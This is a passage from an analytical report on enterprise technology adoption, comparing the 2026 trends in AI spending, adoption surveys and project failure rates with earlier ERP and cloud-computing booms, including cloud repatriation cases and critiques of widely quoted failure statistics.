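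These answers make it likely that moving some work back from the cloud is common, but they don't show how much work moved back or how much moved into the cloud. A company may also bring back one program because it was set up badly in the cloud, without changing its strategy, which is why S&P Global called "repatriation" a loaded term.

### Two companies that left

The best-known reversal is that of the file-storage company Dropbox, which from 2016 moved most of its work from the public cloud to custom-built machines in leased data-centre space. In its stock market listing documents, Dropbox put the saving at nearly $75 million over two years. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service, rose from 33 per cent in 2015 to 67 per cent in 2017. Dropbox attributed the rise mainly to both the move and higher revenue.

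A smaller company, 37signals, makes the project-management program Basecamp and the email service HEY. It was spending $3.2 million a year on the cloud when it decided to leave in 2022. It spent about $700,000 on servers and moved its main programs onto them in 2023. David Heinemeier Hansson, its chief technology officer, reported in October 2024 that the yearly cloud bill had fallen to $1.3 million, and he expected savings of more than $10 million over five years. The rest of the bill was for file storage, which the company planned to move later.

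Both companies had steady, predictable workloads and engineers who could run their own machines. 37signals already had space and power in a data centre, which kept its costs down. Without the cloud, a retailer that needs ten times its usual capacity for one week in November would have to buy machines that sit idle for the rest of the year. Both companies also tend to publicise their successes, and a company whose return from the cloud went badly has less reason to publish its figures.

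By the definitions used here, Dropbox and 37signals retrenched in their use of rented cloud. They did not reduce their computing overall, because they ran the same services on machines they controlled.

### Do mature companies pay too much?

Wang and Casado (2021), of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argue in *The Cost of Cloud, a Trillion Dollar Paradox* that such cases should be far more common. They accept that a young company should start in the cloud, because it can begin at once and pay only for what it needs. As the company matures, its growth slows and investors look harder at profits, while its cloud bill has become one of its largest costs. By then its engineers have spent years building products around the supplier's services, and leaving could take years.

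To estimate the damage, they put the combined yearly cloud bill of 50 listed software companies at $8 billion. Based on conversations with experts, they assumed that running the same work on the companies' own machines would cost half as much, saving $4 billion a year. Investors at the time valued these companies at 24 to 25 times their gross profit, so the saving would add about $100 billion to their combined market value. Extending the same calculation to other large technology companies raised the estimate to more than $500 billion.

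The last step depends heavily on share prices in May 2021. At ten times gross profit instead of 25, the same saving would be worth $40 billion. A multiple of 25 also reflects investors' hopes for rapid growth, but running servers more cheaply raises a company's profit once without making the business grow faster.

The assumed saving of half is also uncertain. Wang and Casado put AWS's operating margin at about 30 per cent, so Amazon spends roughly 70 cents for each dollar of revenue. To halve its bill, a customer would have to do the same work for 50 cents, which is less than Amazon spends, and without Amazon's scale. This is possible because Amazon's costs include research and marketing that the customer doesn't need, but it is a demanding assumption to make about 50 companies.

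SiliconANGLE's *Cloud costs ignite fresh debate in tech community* (2021) described the argument that followed, and the trade publication The Next Platform praised the analysis. Wang and Casado conceded much of the case against leaving the cloud. A company that leaves needs a strong infrastructure team, must rewrite software and may distract its engineers from the products that bring in customers. Even the companies most determined to leave kept 10 to 30 per cent or more of their work there. In his letter for 2022, Jassy added that the cloud offers flexibility, because a customer whose business contracts can return rented capacity but not a data centre.

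Companies can also save a lot while staying in the cloud. Wang and Casado cite Segment, which handles customer data for other businesses. Segment cut its infrastructure costs by 30 per cent while its traffic grew by 25 per cent, so its cost per unit of traffic fell by 44 per cent. That is close to the saving Wang and Casado expected from leaving the cloud.

Such large potential savings suggest considerable waste. The most widely quoted estimates come from Flexera, a company that sells software for managing technology spending. In its yearly survey, cloud users guessed that they wasted 32 per cent of their spending in 2022 and 27 per cent in 2024. Wang and Casado report that outside tools for reducing bills can save 10 to 40 per cent, but one of their main experts was a founder of a company that sold such a tool. Their firm invests in technology companies, and they end the article by suggesting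 that the largest opportunity in infrastructure may lie in this area. Nearly everyone who produces these estimates gains if buyers believe the waste is large, though that does not make the estimates wrong.

Waste is also a poor measure of overshoot, because wasted spending counts as overshoot only if customers cut it and do not restore it. Even if customers had cut waste equal to 28 per cent of all spending in 2023, two years of growth at that year's rate would have returned the market to its previous size.

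### Slower growth or retrenchment?

Some cloud customers bought more capacity than they needed and gave it up once they looked closely at their bills. Nobody has shown how much of the market did this, but the market as a whole did not retrench on any available measure. The share of EU firms buying cloud services rose by 7.4 percentage points between 2023 and 2025, and suppliers' revenue grew throughout the slowdown. Since customers were also finding cheaper ways to do the same work, their use probably grew faster than their spending.

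If Wang and Casado are right that leaving the cloud takes years, some companies kept paying because they were stuck, not because they were satisfied. The definition of overshoot excludes customers who regret adopting the cloud but stay. They still count as users, though, when measuring how fast a technology spreads.

Premise 1, that both technologies overshot and then retrenched, is even weaker for the cloud than for ERP. ERP purchases fell for a time, but cloud purchases kept growing and relatively few customers left completely.

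The histories of ERP and cloud computing both include a sharp slowdown after a boom, which causes a much shorter delay than a retreat. If AWS had grown by 29 per cent again in 2023, its revenue would have reached about $103 billion that year. It reached $108 billion in 2024, so the slowdown delayed that level of revenue by a year at most.

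## How far companies have adopted AI and where they have cut back

The share of companies that use AI kept rising through the autumn of 2026, and total spending reached a new peak in October, according to the most detailed payment data available. In the spring, some employers had pushed staff to use as much AI as possible. The heaviest spenders cut back in August, but by October they were spending more than in July. Token prices fell steeply over the same months, so companies' use of AI grew much faster than their bills.

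### What the adoption figures count

Estimates of how many companies use AI range from about a fifth to nearly nine in ten, largely because they cover different companies. The lowest comes from a US Census Bureau survey that covers all kinds of employers, most of them very small, and counts a business as a user if it used AI in the previous two weeks. The Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a panel of 1.2 million, so each business answers once every twelve weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

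The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* reports that 19.8 per cent of firms used AI in early May 2026. The share was 37 per cent among firms with at least 250 employees. By sector, it was 39.7 per cent in information, which includes software and publishing, and about 14 per cent in retail.

More recent surveys show higher AI use. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Census results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that the national rate rose from 17.3 per cent in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in the survey that ended on October 4, 2026. Willison calculated that the rate among firms with 250 or more employees averaged 40.7 per cent over the six surveys up to that date.

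The Bureau has changed the question twice in a year. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". Since then it has asked about use in any business function, which includes tasks such as drafting emails, so the old and new results are not comparable. In October 2026 an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI", though the Bureau explains on the form that this is the former AI. The first two results with the new wording were 24.2 and 25.0 per cent, so the change seems to have confused few respondents.

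Ramp, an American company that sells corporate cards and bill-payment software, measures AI adoption from payments rather than survey answers. Its index counts a business as having adopted AI if it paid for an AI product or service during the month. Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 56.8 per cent of the more than 85,000 businesses in the sample did so in October 2026.

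Ramp's customers are disproportionately start-ups and technology-minded firms, as the software investor Jason Lemkin noted in SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). They also differ from other firms in the same industry. In September, half of the retailers on Ramp paid for AI, more than three times the Census rate for retailers in May. Ramp's method misses free tools and staff who use their own accounts, and it counts subscriptions that nobody uses.

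The highest estimate comes from the consulting firm McKinsey, which surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. Nearly nine in ten said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function. Organisations with revenue above $1 billion are a tiny fraction of all firms, but 36 per cent of McKinsey's respondents worked at one, as Benaich (2026) notes in *AI adoption in 2026*, which compares the three measures.

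*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives, found that 69 per cent of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia actively used AI. That share falls between Ramp's and McKinsey's figures.

| Who is counted | Period | What counts as adoption | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms with employees | early May 2026 | used AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 19.8 |
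| US firms with employees | October 19 to November 1, 2026 | the same, with "Super Intelligence" in the question | 25.0 |
| Ramp's business customers | October 2026 | paid for an AI product or service that month | 56.8 |
| Firms in four countries, through senior executives | published February 2026 | firm actively uses AI | 69 |
| McKinsey's respondents in 97 countries | May to June 2026 | organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | nearly 90 |

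The Census figure is the best guide to how many American firms use AI, though it is probably somewhat low. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed firms' answers to a longer set of Census questions covering November 2025 to January 2026. It found that firms whose workers used AI for their tasks employed 41 per cent of the workforce. But *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that, in a separate survey of individuals, about 41 per cent said they used generative AI for work in November 2025. Both figures can be right only if nearly everyone in those firms used AI. More likely, some of the managers who fill in the Census form do not know that their staff use it.

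### How much adopters use it

Most companies that use AI use it in only a few parts of the business. Bonney and colleagues found that 18 per cent of firms used AI in at least one business function, and that these firms had 32 per cent of employment. Of the firms using it, 57 per cent did so in three functions or fewer. The most common functions were sales and marketing (52 per cent), strategy and business development (45 per cent) and information technology (41 per cent). Workers mainly used AI to write text, analyse documents and search for information, and in 65 per cent of firms they used it for three tasks or fewer.

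More than two-thirds of the executives in *Firm Data on AI* regularly used AI themselves, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. As with machine tools in British engineering, the share of firms that have AI is a poor measure of how much of their work depends on it.

### The dips of 2025

Adoption has appeared to fall before. Ramp's index fell by 0.1 percentage points in June 2025 and by 0.7 points that September, to 43.8 per cent (Ramp Economics Lab, *Are we in an AI bubble?*, 2025). It recovered to 44.8 per cent in October (Ramp, *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*) and stayed at about 45 per cent in November, with small falls in finance and technology (Ramp, *Business AI adoption flatlines*). By March 2026 it had reached 50.4 per cent (Ramp, *As AI adoption crosses 50%, the tokenmaxxing economy splits off and up*, 2026).

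The Census survey seemed to show a decline among large firms in the same year. The investment company Apollo Global Management published a chart in September 2025 in which the rate for firms with 250 or more employees fell from about 14 to 12 per cent over the summer. The survey switched to a broader question two months later, which ended that series. Under the new question, the rate for firms of the same size rose from around 30 per cent in February 2026 to 40.7 per cent in October, so the decline did not last.

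AI adoption across firms of all sizes had been rising quickly in the old series. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation in Washington, puts it at 4.6 per cent at the start of 2024 and 10 per cent in September 2025.

### From leaderboards to spending caps

In early 2026 some large companies treated heavy use of AI as a goal in itself. Amazon ranked employees on a leaderboard by the number of tokens they used, and Meta considered AI use in performance reviews, according to *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026). The practice became known as "tokenmaxxing". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, insisted that an engineer paid $500,000 a year should use $250,000 worth of tokens, according to *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026).

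Average monthly token spending among businesses on Ramp rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026, equivalent to growth of about 24 per cent a month, according to Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown*.

Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months. Its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to connect the rising bill for Claude with anything customers would notice. Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each coding tool, a company spokesperson told Bloomberg (*Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, 2026).

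The cap is loose. It applies only to coding agents, and spending on one tool does not reduce the allowance for another, so an engineer with two tools can still spend $36,000 a year. Each allowance is about 90 times what the median AI-buying firm on Ramp spends per employee. Willison (2026), commenting on the Bloomberg story, argued that the overrun was unsurprising because Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have known how popular coding agents would become. If he is right, Uber forecast poorly, and the overrun is weak evidence that it bought more AI than it wanted.

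Besides setting limits, as Apple, AT&T and Meta did, companies pulled back in other ways. Amazon and Meta dropped their leaderboards in May, and Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, stopped judging employees on their use of AI. Microsoft began cancelling its engineers' licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Microsoft owns GitHub, which sells a rival product, so at least some of the engineers may have switched tools without using AI any less. The business software company ServiceNow reportedly also spent its full-year budget early. An AI consultant described a client that spent half a billion dollars in one month because it had set no limits on its employees' Claude accounts, though neither the client nor the bill is public.

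A leaderboard probably produces overshoot, because it rewards employees for using tokens they do not need. If use fell after the ranking ended, the company had been spending more than it was willing to sustain. But Amazon and Meta have not disclosed whether use fell or by how much.

Cloudera's survey of technology specialists, which asked about moves out of public clouds, also found that 95 per cent of enterprises had delayed or cancelled AI projects because of infrastructure or governance problems (Tarre, 2026, *Cloudera survey finds AI projects hit governance strain*). In the same survey, 77 per cent said they were actively using AI, and 72 per cent thought their data systems needed a significant overhaul, which is the kind of work Cloudera sells. Like the surveys about leaving the cloud, this one counts a company the same whether it delayed one project or all of them, so the 95 per cent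 figure does not measure total use of AI.

### The August fall among the heaviest spenders

Ramp's figures on spending per employee come closest to a monthly record of the cutbacks. They cover only firms that pay for AI, and the figures for the top 1 per cent and the top 10 per cent are medians within each group.

| 2026 | Top 1%, as first published ($ per employee) | Top 1%, as later revised ($) | Top 10% ($) | Median firm ($) |
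|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 7,449 | – | 611 | 11.38 |
| July | about 7,400 | 9,873 | 650 | 11.95 |
| August | 7,205 | 8,568 | 740 | 14.74 |
| September | 9,568 | – | 813 | 15.70 |
| October | about 10,200 | – | 801 | 16.32 |

Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* reported that spending by the top 1 per cent rose by 14.1 per cent in May. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* published the first figures for July. In August, spending by the top 1 per cent fell by 9.7 per cent, from a revised $7,976 to $7,205, which *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* presented as a warning for AI suppliers.

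Ramp's later revisions changed its figures far more than the August fall had. It raised its July figure by a third, from about $7,400 to $9,873, partly because some transactions had reached its database late. The revised fall in August was 13 per cent. Spending recovered most of that in September, and October's $10,200 was about 3 per cent above July. Ramp reported a 9 per cent rise for October, which implies that it had by then lowered its September figure to around $9,400. All the figures are provisional, and first readings have mostly been too low.

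A 13 per cent fall is also small for this group. Among the biggest spenders, AI costs rise by 50 per cent or more in about one month out of four, so large swings in both directions are normal.

One explanation Kharazian offered for the August decline was that many engineers were on holiday. Ramp had seen similar declines around November and December. Holidays would matter less if agents mostly ran unattended, but Stevens (2026) found in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that business token use still falls sharply at weekends. Kharazian put more weight on falling prices and on companies starting to choose cheaper models.

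The top 1 per cent of firms by spending provide 80 per cent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses on Ramp. When these firms cut their spending by 13 per cent, the two suppliers lose about 10 per cent of that revenue, and all other customers together would have to spend 52 per cent more to make up the loss. New adopters replace little of the lost revenue. SaaStr calculated that one firm in the top 1 per cent with 100 employees spends as much as about 600 median firms of the same size.

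AI spending is uneven outside Ramp's sample as well. More than half the firms in a survey by the Atlanta Fed (2026) expected to spend no more than $200 per employee in 2026. That is under $17 a month, very close to Ramp's median. The top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800 per employee.

Most of the heaviest spenders are venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies, and engineering teams account for 72 per cent of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. A change in start-up funding or in the price of coding agents would therefore affect most of these companies at once. Spending may be starting to spread beyond engineering, since customer service teams' share of the assigned total rose from 0.8 per cent in June to 13.3 per cent in October.

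### Price, volume and the number of buyers

Of the quantities that determine spending, only the price clearly fell in 2026. Businesses on Ramp paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens at the peak in March and $0.68 in early September, a fall of 41 per cent. To keep spending level, they had to buy 69 per cent more tokens:

1.15 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 1.69

Suppliers caused part of the decline by cutting their prices. OpenAI reduced the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 per cent after launch, and Anthropic announced price cuts in August. Prices had been rising in the spring, when the newest models cost more than the ones they replaced.

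Customers caused the rest by choosing cheaper models. Some companies made a mid-range model the default for all their staff. The share of tokens from the most advanced models, known as frontier models, fell from a peak of 53 per cent in August to 45 per cent by early September.

Ramp's average price therefore reflects both changes in suppliers' prices and firms' shifts between models. Suppose a firm buys 100 million tokens a month from a model that costs $2 per million, then moves half of that work to a model that costs $0.50. Its bill falls from $200 to $125 and its average price from $2 to $1.25, although no supplier has changed a price. At constant prices, the firm has cut its spending by 37.5 per cent, while its token count is unchanged. If the cheaper model does the moved work equally well, the firm has stopped overpaying, but if the work gets worse, it has accepted a loss of quality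 that the token count does not show.

A month after Anthropic released Fable 5, then the best and most expensive model available, it made up 6 per cent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4 per cent of their spending there. Kharazian took this to be an upper limit on what companies would pay for quality. But companies have not moved steadily towards cheap models. In October the most advanced models took 69.5 per cent of spending, slightly more than in September. Kharazian (2026) also reported in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* that companies were beginning to buy image and video generation, which costs more than text.

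Token use kept growing. In a smaller sample of businesses that track their tokens with Ramp's software, the number of tokens was 37.1 per cent higher in the week to October 23 than four weeks earlier, while spending was 8.9 per cent higher. The average price per token therefore fell by about 21 per cent (1.089 ÷ 1.371 ≈ 0.79). New users of the software could explain some of the growth in both figures, but not why tokens grew faster than spending.

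Spending alone can be misleading, as OpenAI's figures show. Its share of token spending in this sample fell from 44.2 to 35.1 per cent over the four weeks, while its share of tokens fell from 40.2 to 37.2 per cent. Because total spending and total tokens were both growing, businesses spent about 14 per cent less on OpenAI's tokens but bought about 27 per cent more of them. Weekly figures are erratic, and Ramp found that over the whole of October token spending rose by 2.1 per cent on OpenAI and by 0.5 per cent on Anthropic.

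Total AI spending by Ramp's customers rose 1.65 per cent in October to a new peak, above its level in March, when tokens were most expensive. The average price of a million tokens from OpenAI and Anthropic fell from $0.76 in late September to $0.56 four weeks later. If token spending moved in line with total AI spending, businesses were buying at least 1.5 times as many tokens as in March, and possibly twice as many.

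The share of businesses on Ramp that had adopted AI also rose, by 12.1 percentage points in the year to September and by about one more point in October. Only a few companies appear to have moved to open or Chinese models, whose use Ramp's data might not capture. In August, 3.6 per cent of businesses on Ramp bought from the platforms that offer such models.

The only unclear trend is whether the heaviest spenders used more or less AI in August. A 13 per cent fall in price would explain the whole drop in their spending. Between the start of August and early September, the average price fell by 38 per cent at OpenAI and 22 per cent at Anthropic, so these firms may well have used more AI that month while paying less. But the average price over August was higher than the price at the end of the month, and these firms may have paid different prices from the average customer, so a small, temporary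 fall in use is possible.

Spending growth has nevertheless slowed drastically. A rise of 1.65 per cent a month compounds to about 22 per cent a year, whereas token spending grew 13-fold in 2025. Ramp sells software for controlling AI costs and gains when finance departments worry about them, but its data show growth in bills slowing.

### Suppliers' revenue

The suppliers' own accounts show the same slowdown on a larger scale. SaaStr used Anthropic's 2026 filing for a stock market listing to calculate that the company's revenue was $4.72 billion in the first quarter, $11.56 billion in the second and $16.96 billion in the third. Quarterly growth fell from about 145 per cent ($6.84 billion) in the second quarter to 47 per cent ($5.40 billion) in the third.

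Price cuts explain some of the difference. SaaStr cites an estimate that they cost Anthropic about $600 million in the third quarter. Adding that back would make the increase $6.0 billion, still less than in the second quarter. SaaStr doubts that summer holidays mattered as much, because an August lull would have had to be about two and a half times as large as the usual Christmas dip to explain the whole shortfall. It would have had to be roughly one and a half times as large to explain just the part that price cuts don't.

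OpenAI's revenue appears to have stopped growing for two months in late 2026. Fortune, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. In September its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said revenue from businesses rose 32 per cent between June and July.

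Flat revenue at one supplier is weak evidence about demand for AI. OpenAI's revenue includes sales to private users as well as businesses. OpenAI also competes with Anthropic for business customers, and a customer that switches to Anthropic reduces OpenAI's revenue without using less AI. OpenAI's prices were also falling fast, so use could have grown a lot while revenue stayed flat. Even so, revenue from metered use tracks actual use more closely than ERP licence sales did.

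### Does AI show the same signs?

Premise 2 of the argument from precedent is that enterprise AI shows the same signs of overshoot and retrenchment as ERP and cloud computing. The evidence so far is against the claim about retrenchment. The adoption rate has risen in both the Census survey and Ramp's payment data, as has the number of tokens that businesses buy. Retrenchment requires a sustained fall, but spending by the top 1 per cent of firms fell for only one month and recovered within the next two.

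Overshoot is harder to rule out. The companies that rewarded token use and then stopped were very likely using more AI than they wanted to keep paying for, and those that moved routine work to cheaper models had been paying for better models than that work needed. But these cuts were smaller in total than the growth in other use. If spending holds at its October level, the market as a whole will not have overshot, even if individual companies did.

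Like the earlier technologies, AI has had a sharp slowdown after a boom. This most closely resembles the cloud in 2022 and 2023, when customers trimmed their bills but total revenue kept growing. AI buyers have likewise responded to high bills by setting caps, switching to cheaper models and getting suppliers to compete on price. Premise 2 therefore holds if the sign it refers to is slower growth, which the cloud's record also supports, but fails if the sign is a retreat.

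The caps came in only a few months ago, and companies could retreat from AI faster than they could have from ERP, because most token spending is metered and a small group of similar firms accounts for most of it. If those firms halved their spending and everyone else spent the same as before, OpenAI and Anthropic would lose 40 per cent of their business revenue, but the adoption rate would hardly change.

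## What failure rates do and do not show

People read failed AI projects, as well as spending caps, as a sign that a retreat from AI is starting. Surveys published in 2025 and 2026 report failure rates from 18 to 95 per cent, but their definitions of failure differ widely. ERP projects had a poor reputation too, so these rates seem to support premise 2, that AI shows the same signs as the earlier technologies. But a technology can spread quickly even while most attempts to use it fail.

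### Four kinds of failure

A project may run late or over budget, be abandoned before anyone uses it, go into use without a measurable return, or harm the business, for instance by losing customers' orders. A system that is late and over budget can still pay for itself many times over, and a company may be right to abandon a cheap trial.

Suppose a company considers 300 ideas and starts 100 projects. It abandons 40 and puts 60 into use. Of the 100, 55 run late or over budget. Of the 60 in use, 30 bring a measurable return and 30 do not, including 3 that cost the company sales.

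| What counts as failure | Projects | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed the business | 3 of 100 | 3 |
| Abandoned before use | 40 of 100 | 40 |
| In use without measurable return | 30 of 60 | 50 |
| Late or over budget | 55 of 100 | 55 |
| No measurable return, including abandoned projects | 70 of 100 | 70 |
| No measurable return, including ideas never started | 270 of 300 | 90 |

Failure rates also depend on when failures are counted. In Hitt, Wu and Zhou's study of SAP's customers, benefits began after 31 months on average, so anyone judging a typical installation by its returns after two years would have called it a failure.

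### ERP projects

The most quoted failure rates for business software come from the Standish Group, an American research firm. In its 1994 survey of IT managers, 16.2 per cent of projects succeeded, meaning they finished on time, on budget and with every feature planned at the start. Another 52.7 per cent finished late, over budget or with features missing, and companies cancelled the remaining 31.1 per cent. The survey covered business software of all kinds, so it does not give a failure rate for ERP.

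Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef objected in 2010 that Standish's definition of success measures how well managers forecast costs and deadlines. A manager who doubles every estimate will nearly always succeed by that definition, whatever the software is worth to the business. Magne Jørgensen and Kjetil Moløkken-Østvold had already questioned Standish's data in 2006, because it showed an average cost overrun of 189 per cent while other surveys found about 33 per cent.

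Figures for ERP itself come from Panorama, a consultancy that advises companies on ERP projects. BCG (2025) cites Panorama data in which roughly a third of projects ran over budget and nearly 20 per cent took longer than expected. Between a third and just over half of the projects therefore missed at least one target, depending on how far the two groups overlap. BCG does not define the terms behind these figures, so a project that overran by a week may count the same as one that overran by two years. The figures also cover recent projects, which benefit from decades of experience that buyers in the 1990s did not have.

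None of these figures measures how often ERP harmed a business. The evidence of harm comes mostly from a few famous cases. The worst is FoxMeyer, an American drug distributor with sales of about $5 billion a year. In 1993 it began installing SAP's software together with automated warehouses, a project that eventually cost more than $100 million. At first the new software could process only about 10,000 order lines a night, compared with 420,000 on the old system. FoxMeyer filed for bankruptcy in 1996, and its rival McKesson bought the main business. The bankruptcy trustee sued SAP and the installers, Andersen Consulting, for $500 million each, and both denied responsibility. FoxMeyer had also cut its prices sharply to win a large contract, so the software was probably not the only cause of the bankruptcy.

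The chocolate maker Hershey spent about $112 million on SAP's ERP software and two other packages. It shortened the schedule to finish before 2000 and switched everything on in July 1999, just as shops were ordering for Halloween. Hershey had sweets in its warehouses but could not get them to customers, and it failed to fill about $100 million of orders. Its third-quarter profit fell 19 per cent. Hershey kept the software, and in 2002 it moved to a newer version in 11 months, about 20 per cent under budget.

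Nike's trouble came from demand-planning software made by i2 Technologies, which Nike was installing as part of a larger programme that also included SAP's ERP. In 2000 the planning software ordered too many shoes that sold badly and too few that sold well. Nike estimated that it lost about $100 million in sales, and its share price fell by about a fifth in a day. Nike moved its shorter-term planning into SAP's software and continued the ERP programme, which had cost about $500 million by 2004.

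Writers on ERP retell these cases because the damage was so severe, so the cases cannot show how common such disasters were. But Hershey and Nike are evidence that a company can keep using a technology after it causes serious harm. Both had sunk large sums into their new systems and had no good way to return to the old ones, which is the reason Hall and Khan gave for expecting firms to keep what they adopt.

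### The 95 per cent figure

The best-known failure rate for AI comes from MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025), which reported that 95 per cent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. NANDA, a project that grew out of the MIT Media Lab, designs ways for AI agents to work together. Kahn's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) described how the figure helped drive down shares of Nvidia, Microsoft and other technology companies that August.

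The report drew on interviews with 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and a review of 300 public AI projects. The figure covers tools built or bought for a particular task, not general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Of the organisations studied, 60 per cent had evaluated such tools, 20 per cent had piloted one and 5 per cent had successfully put one into use. A tool counted as successful if users or executives credited it with a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit.

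The 95 per cent therefore includes the 80 per cent of organisations that never ran a pilot, as the podcast host Rob Wiblin pointed out (Wiblin 2026). Among the organisations that did run one, 5 in 20, or 25 per cent, succeeded. Failing the test for success is also very different from getting no return, as the Wharton professor Kevin Werbach noted (*MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*, 2025). A tool that saved each user an hour a week might well fail the test. Werbach added that the interviewers had a question about return on investment, but that the report gives no tally of the answers.

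The sample is also tiny. Five per cent of 52 organisations is two or three. Even if MIT NANDA had drawn the 52 at random, three successes would fit a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 16 per cent. Wiblin called the corrected figure of 25 per cent very impressive, given the weak models of 2024 and the demanding test, but it rests on only about ten organisations that ran pilots. Three successes out of ten would fit a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

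Other figures in the report are hard to reconcile with either rate. Tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67 per cent of the time, and tools built in-house about 33 per cent. Any mix of the two would give an overall rate of at least 33 per cent, well above both 25 and 5 per cent. MIT NANDA may have counted projects in one place and organisations in another, or applied a looser test of success, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

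General chatbots did much better. Nearly 40 per cent of organisations had deployed them, and staff at more than 90 per cent of companies regularly used personal AI tools for work. MIT NANDA gave this adoption less weight because chatbots mainly help individuals work faster, without a visible effect on profits. It favoured agents that remember and learn, which NANDA itself works on. Kahn found no sign that the project had skewed its results, but he warned readers to consider the source.

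Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, countered the MIT NANDA report with a database of more than 130 companies that cite gains from AI. He admitted that his collection is biased too, because he was looking for successes. Romero (2025), in *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies*, cited an October 2025 Wharton report in which 75 per cent of enterprises already had a positive return on generative AI. The MIT NANDA and Wharton results can be compatible, because a company whose staff save time with a chatbot but whose one custom tool failed could count as a failure in the first report and a success in the second.

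### Abandoned pilots

A more reliable figure comes from a survey of 1,006 mid-level and senior staff in North America and Europe, which S&P Global (2025) published in May. The share of companies abandoning most of their AI projects before production had risen from 17 to 42 per cent in a year. On average, companies scrapped 46 per cent of projects between the proof of concept (an early trial of whether an idea works) and wider use.

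The survey question, given in S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025), asked respondents what percentage of such trials their organisation had abandoned, "to the best of your knowledge". The answers are therefore estimates, some from people who saw only part of the company's work. The survey took place in October and November 2024, so it covers projects built on that year's models, although people often cite it as a 2025 result.

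In the same survey, the share of organisations using generative AI rose from 41 to 60 per cent, 13 percentage points more than respondents had forecast a year earlier. S&P Global blamed the failures partly on that haste. Forty-six per cent of organisations that had invested in generative AI saw no strong positive effect on any of seven business goals, yet 76 per cent reported at least some positive effect on revenue growth. A reader could take a failure rate of 24, 42 or 46 per cent from this survey, depending on the measure.

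Journalists often report a share of companies as a share of projects. Kahn, for example, reported S&P Global's 42 per cent, a share of companies, as the proportion of pilots abandoned. The News International's *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026) seems to misreport a survey by the consulting firm Deloitte in the same way. According to Sneider (2026), the survey of 3,235 respondents found that 25 per cent of firms had moved at least 40 per cent of their pilots into production.

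These are very different claims. Deloitte's finding fits any average success rate from 10 per cent to almost 55 per cent. The average would be 10 per cent if that quarter of firms moved exactly 40 per cent of their pilots and the others moved none. It would be almost 55 per cent if the quarter moved every pilot and the others just under 40 per cent.

The most quoted failure figure for agents is a forecast by Gartner (2025), which predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40 per cent of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor control of risks. Gartner published the forecast with a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, which covered how much their organisations had invested in agents but not cancellations. In the same announcement it predicted that a third of business software would include agents by 2028, up from less than 1 per cent in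 2024, so it evidently thought many cancellations were compatible with rapid growth.

The surveys of 2026 give a similar picture. The highest abandonment figure, 54 per cent, is from *New Research Reveals 54% of Enterprises Have Abandoned Agentic AI Projects* (2026), published in November by SnapLogic, which sells software for connecting business systems. The figure is a share of companies, so it can be high even where few projects fail. If each company ran five agent projects and each project had a 15 per cent chance of being dropped, 56 per cent of companies would drop at least one.

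The lowest figure comes from the AI company CambrianEdge.ai. The news agency ANI reported in June (*AI Rollback*, 2026) that 18 per cent of organisations in the company's research had abandoned or rolled back AI projects, while more than 80 per cent saw no meaningful improvement in productivity. Most of the organisations that saw no meaningful improvement had therefore not yet abandoned or rolled back their projects.

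Other surveys measure how far AI has spread inside companies. *International report shows only a quarter of companies are scaling AI successfully* (Kitson, 2026) cites a Gartner survey of 1,303 respondents in which 22 per cent of organisations had extended AI across several business units or put it first in how they work. The other 78 per cent include companies that are still trying, or that need AI in only one department. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that in McKinsey's survey of May and June, 40 per cent of respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22 per cent.

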